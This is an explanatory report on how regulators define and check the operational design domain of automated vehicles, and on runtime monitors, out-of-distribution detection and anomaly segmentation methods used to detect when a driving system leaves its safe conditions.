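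The drafters took longer to agree on how to treat operation outside the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise in which they replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and "The ADS" with "An ADS feature". Both changes make sense under J3016. A car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking, so it can leave the ODD of the first and still be able to use the second. "Violation" also suggests wrongdoing, but a car that drives through fog to reach a safe stopping place may be doing what its designers intended.

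Under a further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer expanding into a new area might not have to change the ODD if the area falls within its existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or traffic behaviour differed from those for which it had demonstrated compliance. WMG had pointed out that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Local driving behaviour is therefore an operating assumption that can change even if the written ODD conditions do not. For example, a robotaxi company moving to a city where drivers routinely edge through red lights might keep its ODD but still need new evidence.

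An ODD may have no geographic condition. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* distinguishes such a system from one with a geofence. Under the proposal, manufacturers would not have to contact authorities in countries where they do not intend to sell or operate the system. To sell or operate it there later, they would need to revise the approval.

Remote assistance is also on the list for later work, and in October 2026 the UK suggested that new requirements might cover what an ADS does when it does not receive the remote support it expects. Such a rule would regulate one of the assumptions that written ODDs often omit. The UK also found that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement in Regulation No. 185, and that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific assessment provision. An authority has to decide for itself how to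 check those requirements.

The guidance, which explains the requirements without adding any, will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. It was on the World Forum's agenda in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Amendments to the two texts will take longer, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a request for a new mandate published on GlobalAutoRegs.

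### Older and national rules

The table compares the UN texts with other rules on the same subject.

| Rule | Who sets the ODD | Who checks it | What the vehicle must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority | Conditions that require a fallback, including ODD exits |
| GTR 26 | Manufacturer | Depends on the country | The same, where a country adopts it |
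| UN Regulation No. 157 | Regulators set the type of road and top speed; the manufacturer can add limits | Type-approval authority | Situations and failures it must manage while active |
| EU 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority | ODD boundaries |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Presumably the manufacturer, as in GTR 26 | Chinese authorities | At Level 3, a user's failure to take over |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (driver assistance) | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority; the driver on the road | Common scenarios, but not every boundary |
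| US federal law | Manufacturer | No federal approval before sale | No specific ADS requirement |

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, the Level 3 motorway feature that Mercedes-Benz and BMW offered. The regulation itself sets part of the ODD. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, drivers can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original version also capped speed at 60 km/h, but later amendments allowed higher speeds.

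A fixed ODD gives the authority something definite to test, and a manufacturer cannot widen it to sell more cars. But regulators have to amend the law whenever the technology improves. The ODD's road requirement is also still met when a stranded motorist walks along the hard shoulder, as in Shakeri's motorway example. Regulation No. 157 covers that situation separately by requiring the active system to manage all situations, including failures.

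The legal rules for a road can also change when the car crosses a border. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments clarifying the requirements for activating lane-keeping systems in several territories.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for vehicles that need no driver. Its performance requirements have separate sections for normal traffic, critical situations, ODD boundaries and failures, so the requirements for reaching the edge of the ODD apply even if nothing in the car has broken and no crash is imminent.

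In 2025, three years after the regulation, the European Commission's research centre published guidance on applying it, in an addendum on the ODD and the tests that authorities conduct for approval (JRC, 2025). The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and it now defines automated valet parking by reference to an ODD (European Commission, 2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system.

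China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the day the UN sent out its treaty notice. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules built on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

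The extra detail is clearest in the fallback rules. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. It must switch on the hazard lights and let the user intervene throughout. After the stop, the system must stay off until the vehicle's powertrain is restarted. The UK's discussion paper still treats deactivation after such a stop as an open question for the UN texts.

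China sets similar requirements for Level 4 systems, with a safe area as an additional stopping place. These rules are more specific, and easier for an inspector to test, than a general duty to reduce risk. They do not guarantee that the system will detect an ODD exit in time to follow them.

### Driver assistance may miss its own limits

UN Regulation No. 171 applies to driver assistance, including hands-free Level 2 systems. Under the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist the driver but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. The manufacturer defines the system's operational boundaries. The regulation allows for the possibility that a system can respond to common scenarios but may not recognise certain environmental conditions.

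Like J3016, Regulation No. 171 leaves the driver to notice when a Level 2 system has left its ODD. A manufacturer can therefore sell a capable system as Level 2 and avoid the harder problem of making it detect the exit itself.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the general federal standards, and no federal authority approves the ODD before sale. In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requested comments on the draft GTR and specifically asked about conflicts with existing US standards and effects on innovation (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

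Safety cases conflict with the US legal requirement that federal vehicle standards be specific and objective, because a safety case relies on an assessor's judgement about whether risk is reasonable. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the GTR into regulation, but that the text may influence what regulators and companies regard as credible evidence. The treaty lets countries adopt stricter rules than the GTR.

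NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, and it plans to release drafts chapter by chapter. Its fifteen possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and driverless deployment. None is named after the ODD, though a chapter on system capabilities could cover it. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

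For now, states can set requirements that federal law does not. California's 2018 deployment rules made manufacturers identify the ODD in their permit applications and certify that their vehicles could not drive themselves in areas outside it. The certification covered areas, where a geofence can enforce the limit, but not weather. Applicants also had to identify common conditions, such as fog or wet roads, in which the vehicle could not operate reliably, or explain how it would safely disengage.

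The United Kingdom helped to draft the UN texts and will probably use them for technical approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use. In July 2026, the government still had to develop the secondary legislation and guidance to implement the Act (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). A manufacturer can therefore start building a safety case on the UN model, but it cannot yet rely on UN approval alone to put a self-driving car on British roads.

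## How does a vehicle check the conditions it has rules for?

A runtime monitor checks, while the vehicle drives, whether a stated condition still holds. The simplest monitors apply the written ODD line by line. For example, the earlier motorway definition requires visibility of at least 200 m. To turn that line into an alarm, engineers have to choose something the car can measure and decide how long a bad result must last. The monitor then has to estimate the measure, compare it with the limit, and predict the next ODD exit.

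According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers use the term "ODD monitoring" both for checks on system variables, such as speed and weather, and for checks on whether the images reaching a neural network resemble those it was designed for. Written ODD rules mostly concern system variables.

### From a written condition to an alarm

The car can measure its speed directly, but it has to estimate visibility from another measurement, such as the greatest distance at which its cameras still detect lane lines. A European Commission (2021) draft on urban shuttles listed limits in measurable terms, including the minimum range of vision in fog, the deepest water the vehicle may drive through, and the maximum wind speed.

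Some attributes combine several measurements. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe an ODD language that can define light rain by droplet size and rate of rainfall, so that a program can derive the category from sensor readings. They also mention cobblestones, which are easy to list as a road surface but hard for a sensor to tell from concrete. The missing smoke detector in Shakeri's example may not matter, because the car's other sensors may still work in smoke.

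Every estimate has some error. Suppose the car estimates visibility at 230 m, with a standard error of 40 m. The estimate is above the 200 m limit, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 23% chance that the true visibility is below it. A designer who accepts only a 10% chance would have to treat any estimate below about 251 m as an ODD exit. With a standard error of 10 m, the cut-off would be 213 m. A less precise sensor therefore reduces the conditions in which the car can drive itself, even though the written limit stays the same.

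Visibility estimates also fluctuate. Spray from a lorry may briefly halve the measured visibility, and a monitor that reacted at once could issue a takeover request whenever the car overtook a lorry in the rain. Designers can require the low reading to last, say, two seconds before the monitor reacts, but a car at 130 km/h travels 72 m in that time. They may also set a higher visibility limit for switching the system back on, so that it doesn't turn on and off repeatedly when visibility is close to 200 m.

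The monitor can give earlier warning if it forecasts the conditions. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a statistical model that predicts the ODD variables one step ahead, uses that prediction to calculate the next, and continues for k steps. The monitor then calculates the probability of an exit:

Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ)

Here Gₜ₊ₖ stands for the ODD variables k steps from now, 𝒢 for the set of permitted values, and Dₜ for the data collected so far. The system issues a standard warning if the probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, a 30% chance of losing visibility would produce a standard warning. The system can also warn of an unexpected change in conditions, which is useful for fog because the previous minute's readings may show no sign of it.

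### Maps, weather and blocked sensors

Fixed conditions are the easiest to predict. If the map shows that the approved stretch of motorway ends in 2 km, a car travelling at 130 km/h has 55 seconds' notice. The monitor must also account for uncertainty in the car's position. If a service road runs 8 m from the motorway, a position estimate that could be off by up to 10 m cannot show which road the car is on.

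A patent by Liu and Qu, *Method to define safe drivable area for automated driving system*, describes a safety monitor that checks the car's estimated position within a high-definition map. The monitor also adjusts the area that each sensor is assumed to cover. Depending on the results, the system passes on the driving commands, limits them, or starts a response designed to keep the car safe despite a failure. The patent does not show whether any car uses this design.

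In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center tested geofence monitors in flight. They flew a drone through four overlapping geofences and classified its position as inside, close to the boundary or outside. They also monitored a corridor around the planned route and timed the drone between waypoints. The satellite receiver gave height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so to get the drone's height above the ground, the monitor had to subtract the ground's elevation, which it took from a map.

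Torens and colleagues suggest that using external weather data may be more practical than measuring rain on board. A weather service can report fog well beyond the range of a car's sensors, but the report may be several minutes old and cover a wide area. The car's own sensors give current, local readings. A designer could use outside data to lower the speed or cancel a trip, as Waymo does when it restricts its service in bad weather, and use the car's sensors to detect conditions missing from that data. The system would then also assume that its data connection works.

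If a sensor fails completely and leaves a condition unknown, the system cannot safely use its machine-learning component, according to Torens and colleagues. A partly blocked sensor is harder to deal with because it keeps producing readings. Tesla's visibility detector is meant to address this problem in driver assistance. In *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Darab and Witcher used 100 events recorded in real driving to establish normal sensor performance, then tested their detection algorithm on degraded sensors in simulation. They warn that bad sensor data could make a car leave the road or stop suddenly in a junction.

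The drone researchers simulated a blocked camera by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, colour saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) were much the same as on other flights, but the images had far fewer edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest edge score with the tape was 0.01, and the lowest without it was 0.1. A threshold between those values would have identified every taped image. But the researchers tested only one kind of blur on one flight, and a clean camera pointed at a blank wall or an empty snowfield might also record few edges.

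### The published conditions of a Level 3 car

Mercedes-Benz published operating conditions for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 motorway system. The US version worked on approved freeways with clear lane markings, in moderate to heavy traffic at up to 40 mph. It also required daylight, clear weather, no roadworks and a driver visible to the interior camera. The company added several sensors to its driver-assistance set, including a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a wetness sensor in the wheel well. The table pairs the conditions with the equipment most likely to check them.

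| Published condition | Likely means of checking it |
|---|---|
| Approved freeway | High-definition map and precise satellite positioning |
| Clear lane markings | Cameras, compared with the map |
| Speed and surrounding traffic | The car's speed sensors, radar, cameras and lidar |
| Daylight and clear weather | Cameras, light and rain sensors, and the wheel-well wetness sensor |
| No roadworks | Cameras, lidar and map updates |
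| Driver available | Interior camera |

The wetness sensor responds to water thrown up by the wheels, so it can detect a wet road after the rain has stopped. It would not detect fog over a dry road, so the cameras or lidar would have to detect the fog from their own loss of range.

Drive Pilot may no longer be available in new cars, given the withdrawal that S&P Global expected.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

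A Level 3 monitor must detect an exit from the system's operating conditions early enough for a person to take over. Under UN Regulation No. 157, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the lane-keeping system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request starts before beginning its own stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) raised the system's original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023. A car travels 361 m in 10 seconds at 130 km/h, compared with 167 m at 60 km/h.

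Suppose the car detects a fog bank 150 m ahead. In the table, it keeps a constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Time until the car reaches the fog | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 150 m | 10.0 s | 28 m |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 9.0 s | 35 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 5.7 s | 87 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 4.2 s | 163 m |

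Only a car travelling at 54 km/h or less can give the driver the full 10 seconds before it enters the fog. At 130 km/h, the car reaches the fog after about four seconds. If the driver uses all 10 seconds, the system has to drive another 211 m outside its ODD. J3016 allows this as part of a fallback, but the manufacturer would need evidence that the sensors still work well enough in the fog.

A forecast could solve the problem if it identified the fog at least 361 m ahead, or 433 m if the monitor waited two seconds to confirm the reading. A car's own sensors may not recognise fog that far away, so the forecast would probably depend on outside data.

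The car could also drive more slowly whenever fog was likely, although 54 km/h would be dangerously slow among motorway traffic travelling at twice that speed. A better option may be to shorten the response by letting the car brake as soon as it detects the fog, without waiting for the driver. The distance it needs is then

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of one second and the same deceleration of 4 m/s², a car can stop within 150 m from about 111 km/h. The same detection range therefore allows roughly twice the speed if the system does not have to wait for a person. Stopping on a motorway has its own risks, so the car would ideally slow down and continue to a safer place.

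Guo's *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* describes a controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), that continuously adjusts the car's speed to keep its braking distance within the sensors' detection range. In the experiments, adding real-time predictions of braking distance improved safety margins and efficiency. Object detectors trained on extreme weather also performed much better than general-purpose ones, so a car can partly compensate for bad weather with a longer detection range, which permits a higher speed.

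### Restricting the ODD during a trip

The same calculation applies when a sensor deteriorates in good weather. With a detection range of 200 m, a delay of one second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car can stop in time from speeds up to about 130 km/h. If a fault cuts the range to 100 m, the limit falls to about 88 km/h. The manufacturer could make the car stop after any such fault or let it continue at the lower speed.

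Colwell and colleagues proposed this second approach in 2018 and called the reduced set of conditions a restricted operational domain. One of their examples was a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that a vehicle in such a degraded mode may still be able to complete its trip.

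*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design's four main parts. Health monitors check the vehicle's subsystems and send their results to a manager, which calculates the current restrictions on the ODD. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within those restrictions. A supervisor then selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. In the example above, the manager would lower the speed limit to 88 km/h, and the monitor would report a violation if the car was still travelling at 110 km/h. The supervisor could respond by slowing the car.

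In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell also implemented the approach as a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. This is evidence that the software can work as designed, but a manufacturer would still have to establish what the vehicle can safely do in each degraded state. Ten subsystems that can each be healthy or degraded produce 1,024 combinations. Grouping these by effect, such as loss of forward range, would make the task more manageable.

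Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", which engineers define by operating conditions, whereas Colwell restricts the ODD according to what still works on the vehicle. The two approaches could be combined, for example by allowing a car with a weakened sensor to drive in daylight but not at night.

More recent work, reviewed in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), also uses ODD monitoring to reduce a vehicle's functions before normal operation becomes unsafe. But the review finds that engineers have used fallback policy less when designing the vehicle's architecture. For instance, a company that has decided a car may continue slowly with a shorter sensor range could use that decision when choosing which sensors need a backup.

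### Generating a monitor from the ODD

If engineers write the ODD and the monitor separately, the two can become inconsistent. The German Aerospace Center has tried generating the monitor from the ODD for aircraft. Its engineers enter the permitted ranges in a graphical tool, which exports them as a YAML file. A program then translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. Each boundary becomes a trigger, which produces a message when its condition is true.

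Torens and colleagues used an ODD for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. The drone had to stay between 20 and 50 m above the ground, with warnings below 25 m and above 45 m. It could not fly faster than 10 m/s or tilt more than 10 degrees. These limits matched the conditions in which the team had recorded the network's training images. From too high up, for instance, people would appear too small.

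The program could not use the altitude limits directly because the drone's log recorded height in millimetres above sea level. In the example code, the limits of 20 and 50 m became 200 and 230 m. The team also had to match each name in the ODD to a name in the log by hand. An error at this stage could produce a faulty monitor from a correct ODD, so the automatically generated monitor still needs to be tested.

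The researchers ran the monitor on recorded flights, where it detected an altitude violation. They also simulated a Boeing 737, with readings every 200 milliseconds, and changed its autopilot settings to push it outside a different ODD. In both tests the monitor checked log files afterward, although RTLola can also run on board.

In later drone tests, Torens and colleagues measured whether the ODD limits were useful. They made twelve flights, some deliberately too high, too low, too fast or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and used mannequins in place of people. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them by hand.

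| | All flights | Within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separated better conditions from worse ones, but the size of the improvement depends on how many extreme flights the team chose to include. Within the ODD, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins. A monitor that checked only altitude, speed and camera angle would have raised no alarm for those misses. The researchers also did not connect the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests do not show how well an aircraft would have responded to an alarm.

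### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

Engineers cannot always state the conditions in which a component works. With a neural network bought from a supplier, for example, they may be able to observe the inputs and outputs but not how the network turns one into the other. They can use test results instead. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun estimates the probability of failure in known conditions during testing, then builds those estimates into a Bayesian model that monitors the system on the road.

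Torfah and colleagues instead learn the monitor from simulated driving. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) explains that they count a history of observations as inside the ODD only if the system will obey its safety rule for the next d time steps, whatever happens in that time. A perfect monitor should therefore raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of the possible continuations end in a collision, though Cluitmans notes that a user might accept such a small risk.

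The learning process runs in a loop:

1. A simulator produces many trips, and a program cuts the recordings into short windows.
2. The program labels each window according to whether the system broke its safety rule d steps later.
3. A learning algorithm trains a monitor to predict the labels.
4. New simulations test whether the monitor's alarms agree with what happens, a process known as conformance testing.
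5. The program adds the disagreements, called counterexamples, to the training data, and the algorithm trains a new monitor.

Counterexamples include missed violations and unnecessary alarms. Designers normally treat missed violations as more serious, but a monitor that always raised an alarm would make the system useless.

The choice of observations can matter as much as the learning method. In one flight-simulator experiment, researchers used 500 runs to train a monitor for a neural network that guided a taxiing aircraft. The monitor received only the weather, time of day and starting position. It learned to raise alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But the aircraft still left the runway where skid marks covered the centreline. When the researchers added skid marks to the observations, a new monitor switched to a backup controller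 after ten time steps on the marks and switched back afterwards. The simulator supplied the position of the marks, but a real aircraft would have to detect them itself.

Cluitmans tested a variant of the loop on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked car. The monitor used the distances from two points on the front of the moving car, how quickly each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It examined five time steps and predicted whether the car would collide ten steps (one second) later. Each of 50 learning cycles added 2,000 simulated trips.

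In the easiest scenario, the cars always collided if they were in the same lane and never did otherwise. The monitor's inputs also included whether the cars shared a lane, and it prevented every collision with a single yes-or-no test. In a less restricted scenario, the collision rate fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles, and the remaining collisions all followed late alarms. The drop came around the time the decision tree grew by about 70 branching points and endpoints.

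In the hardest scenario, the car had to pull out from behind the parked one. Collisions were rare, but in some later cycles the monitor raised an alarm on nearly 100% of trips. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting, in which a model follows its training examples too closely, and considers the monitors from the early cycles better overall. Adding counterexamples therefore did not reliably improve the monitor. The one-second horizon is long enough for automatic braking, the response used in these tests, but far too short for a driver to take over from a Level 3 system.

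*EvoEye* (2026) uses feedback from the current monitor to search for simulated scenarios that expose the monitor's weaknesses, within a fixed amount of simulation time. Adding recordings does little for a fixed set of rules unless engineers also rewrite them.

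## How can a neural network tell that an input is unfamiliar, and how often is it wrong?

A rule-based monitor checks conditions that somebody chose in advance, such as rain, speed or visibility, so it has no rule for a sofa on the motorway or a lorry carrying traffic lights. To catch these, engineers use a monitor that scores how far an input departs from the network's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. A car processes tens of thousands of images an hour, so a false alarm rate that looks excellent in a research paper may still produce too many alarms for the monitor to be useful in traffic.

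### Changed appearance and new content

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The model has learned to recognise lanes, cars and pedestrians, but their colours and contrast are different after dark. Fog, a blurred lens or a new type of camera can have a similar effect.

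Semantic shift is a change in what the scene contains. The clearest case is an object of a class the network never learned, such as an elephant. A network whose only labels are "car", "person" and "lorry" will give the elephant one of them, possibly with high confidence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also counts new attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between them as semantic shift. For example, a network may correctly identify both a lorry and the traffic lights it is carrying, but the car may still brake for a red light that isn't controlling traffic.

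The two kinds of shift call for different checks. The average brightness of an image reveals nightfall but not an elephant in good light. Researchers can also easily build a detector for one kind and believe it detects the other. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate intact roads from damaged ones. It reached an AUROC of about 1.0, meaning it almost always gave a damaged road a higher score than an intact one (guessing gives 0.5). But the images of intact and damaged roads came from separate collections, taken with different cameras in different countries. The researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart.

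### Four scores

A classifier ends with one raw output for each class, fᵢ(x). The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x). If no class gets a high probability, the monitor treats the input as unfamiliar. But a network can assign a very high probability to an input far from anything in its training data.

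Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed calculating an "energy" from the same outputs:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Familiar inputs should have low energy, meaning a large negative number. The formula can include a temperature, set to 1 here. Three sets of outputs show how the two scores differ.

| Raw outputs | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
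|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2) | 0.9993 | −10.0 |
| (3, −5, −5) | 0.9993 | −3.0 |
| (9.3, 9.3, 2) | 0.50 | −10.0 |

Subtracting 7 from every number in (10, 2, 2) gives (3, −5, −5). Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so the probability does not change. Energy also depends on their size, so it rises by 7. Liu and colleagues show how the two scores are related:

log S(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

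This is about −10 + 10 = 0 for (10, 2, 2) and −3 + 3 = 0 for (3, −5, −5), so adding the largest output removes the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

The size of the outputs is informative because training tends to lower the energy of the examples the network learns from. However, an unfamiliar image that happens to produce (10, 2, 2) will still pass both checks. Energy also doesn't reveal the problem in the last row, where the network rates two classes about equally likely. The energy is almost the same as for a confident answer, but the highest probability is only 0.50.

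Liu and colleagues tested the softmax and energy scores on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar photographs, then tried six collections of other images, including textures and house numbers. On average, the monitor wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images with the softmax score and 33% with energy. The network's highest probability was 0.99 for one house-number image and 1.0 for a familiar photograph, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19, respectively.

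Energy's advantage was smaller across all possible thresholds, where the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. By that measure, softmax did better than energy on the textures and the house numbers. Retraining the network to give a large set of unrelated images higher energy reduced the share of unfamiliar images it accepted to 3.3%. This method requires examples of unfamiliar things in advance, and what a vehicle later encounters on the road may not resemble them.

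Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers z that a network calculates from an image before it produces its final outputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the average features of the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, a departure of 5 units from the average is very unusual for the first but unremarkable for the second. This approach assumes that the features form a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters (*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2024).

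The nearest-neighbour score makes no such assumption. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

D(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If the training examples form a ring, a point at the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero because it lies at the average. Its nearest neighbours are all far away, so the nearest-neighbour score flags it. Measuring the distance to, say, the tenth neighbour instead of the first also prevents one unusual training image from making a strange input look normal. But the vehicle has to store many examples and search them while driving.

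Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used a similar score. They turned descriptions of past observations into vectors with a small language model, then compared each new observation with the most similar stored ones. To set the threshold, they scored each stored observation against the others, but not against itself, since that would be a perfect match. They then took the 95th percentile of these scores, which by design flags about 5% of ordinary observations.

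The researchers tested the method on written scenarios for three kinds of robot, including 840 scenarios for a driverless taxi. Once the stored examples covered enough ordinary objects and situations, the method was more accurate than asking GPT-4 directly whether an observation was unusual. Replacing the similarity score with the Mahalanobis distance made little difference. Variety in the stored examples mattered more than their number, so another thousand hours of driving on the same motorway would probably add little.

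### Finding an unknown object in the picture

An ordinary segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, sky or another known class. Anomaly segmentation adds a second map that scores how poorly each pixel fits those classes, and a cluster of high scores on the road may be an obstacle. This map can reveal a small box 80 metres ahead that may barely change a score for the whole image. It also shows where the box is, which the car needs to know to steer around it.

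Researchers compare these methods on shared collections of images. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for large, varied anomalies and another for small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes has a "Static" set of street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and a "Lost and Found" set with real objects on real roads.

A common measure in this field is FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Another measure, AUPR, summarises precision and recall for anomalous pixels over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100.

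*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its method, which needs no retraining, reached an AUPR of 92.83 and an FPR95 of 2.89% on the large-anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. That is about level with an earlier method called Maskomaly. The new method did better on small obstacles, where it raised AUPR by 4.68 points and lowered FPR95 by 2.43 points. RPL+CoroCL, which learns from examples of foreign objects, still had the best overall results in the comparison.

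*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 2.3% on the Fishyscapes Static validation images. That AUROC is only 0.4 points higher than that of Mask2Anomaly, the method the paper builds on. On the large-anomaly images in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the new method improved AUPR by 6.4 points. Detecting the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static is therefore nearly solved, and the harder datasets are more useful for distinguishing between methods.

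An FPR95 of 2.89% is low for a benchmark, but the rest of the car's software still has to handle the errors. At that rate, a full-HD image of about two million pixels would contain about 60,000 wrongly flagged pixels, enough to fill a square 245 pixels wide. If they are scattered specks, software can filter them out by ignoring small clusters, but this may also remove a real obstacle that looks small, such as a distant brick. If they form one patch on the road, the car may brake unnecessarily.

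Pixel scores can also hide missed objects. Suppose a picture contains a fallen tree of 10,000 pixels and a brick of 200. A method that finds the whole tree and misses the brick detects 98% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the two obstacles.

### When several planners disagree

Perception may work perfectly and the car may still have no good idea of what to do, for example at its first roundabout. One way to detect this is to train several planning models and compare their opinions of the same route. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained each model to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a planned path y in a scene x. Their measure of disagreement is the variance of those estimates across the models:

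u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

Models trained on slightly different samples of the same driving data tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to diverge where they have to extrapolate. For example, if three models give log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is about 0.007, but if they give −2, −4 and −9, it is about 8.7.

The researchers trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the training had not included. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between the models was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not, because one model can assign a high likelihood to a wrong prediction and there is no other model to compare it with.

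Using the models' disagreement to choose a path also improved the driving. The planner chose the path that scored best under the most pessimistic model and completed 42% of roundabout trips, compared with 20% for a planner with one model. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough to brake, but four seconds is less than half the 10 seconds a Level 3 driver gets under UN Regulation No. 157.

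*Mimir* (2025), which describes a driving planner, objects to the extra computation that ensembles require, since developers have to train every model and the car has to run them all. A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If that data includes no flooded roads, all of the models may output a plan to drive on, and the variance between their outputs will be low.

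Planners of different kinds might share fewer mistakes. In one simulated scene in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a learned planner kept driving and hit a car after four seconds, scoring 1 out of 100. A textbook planner, working from the same detected objects, passed the car on the left and scored 99. Across the test, nine of sixteen textbook planners drove better than the learned one.

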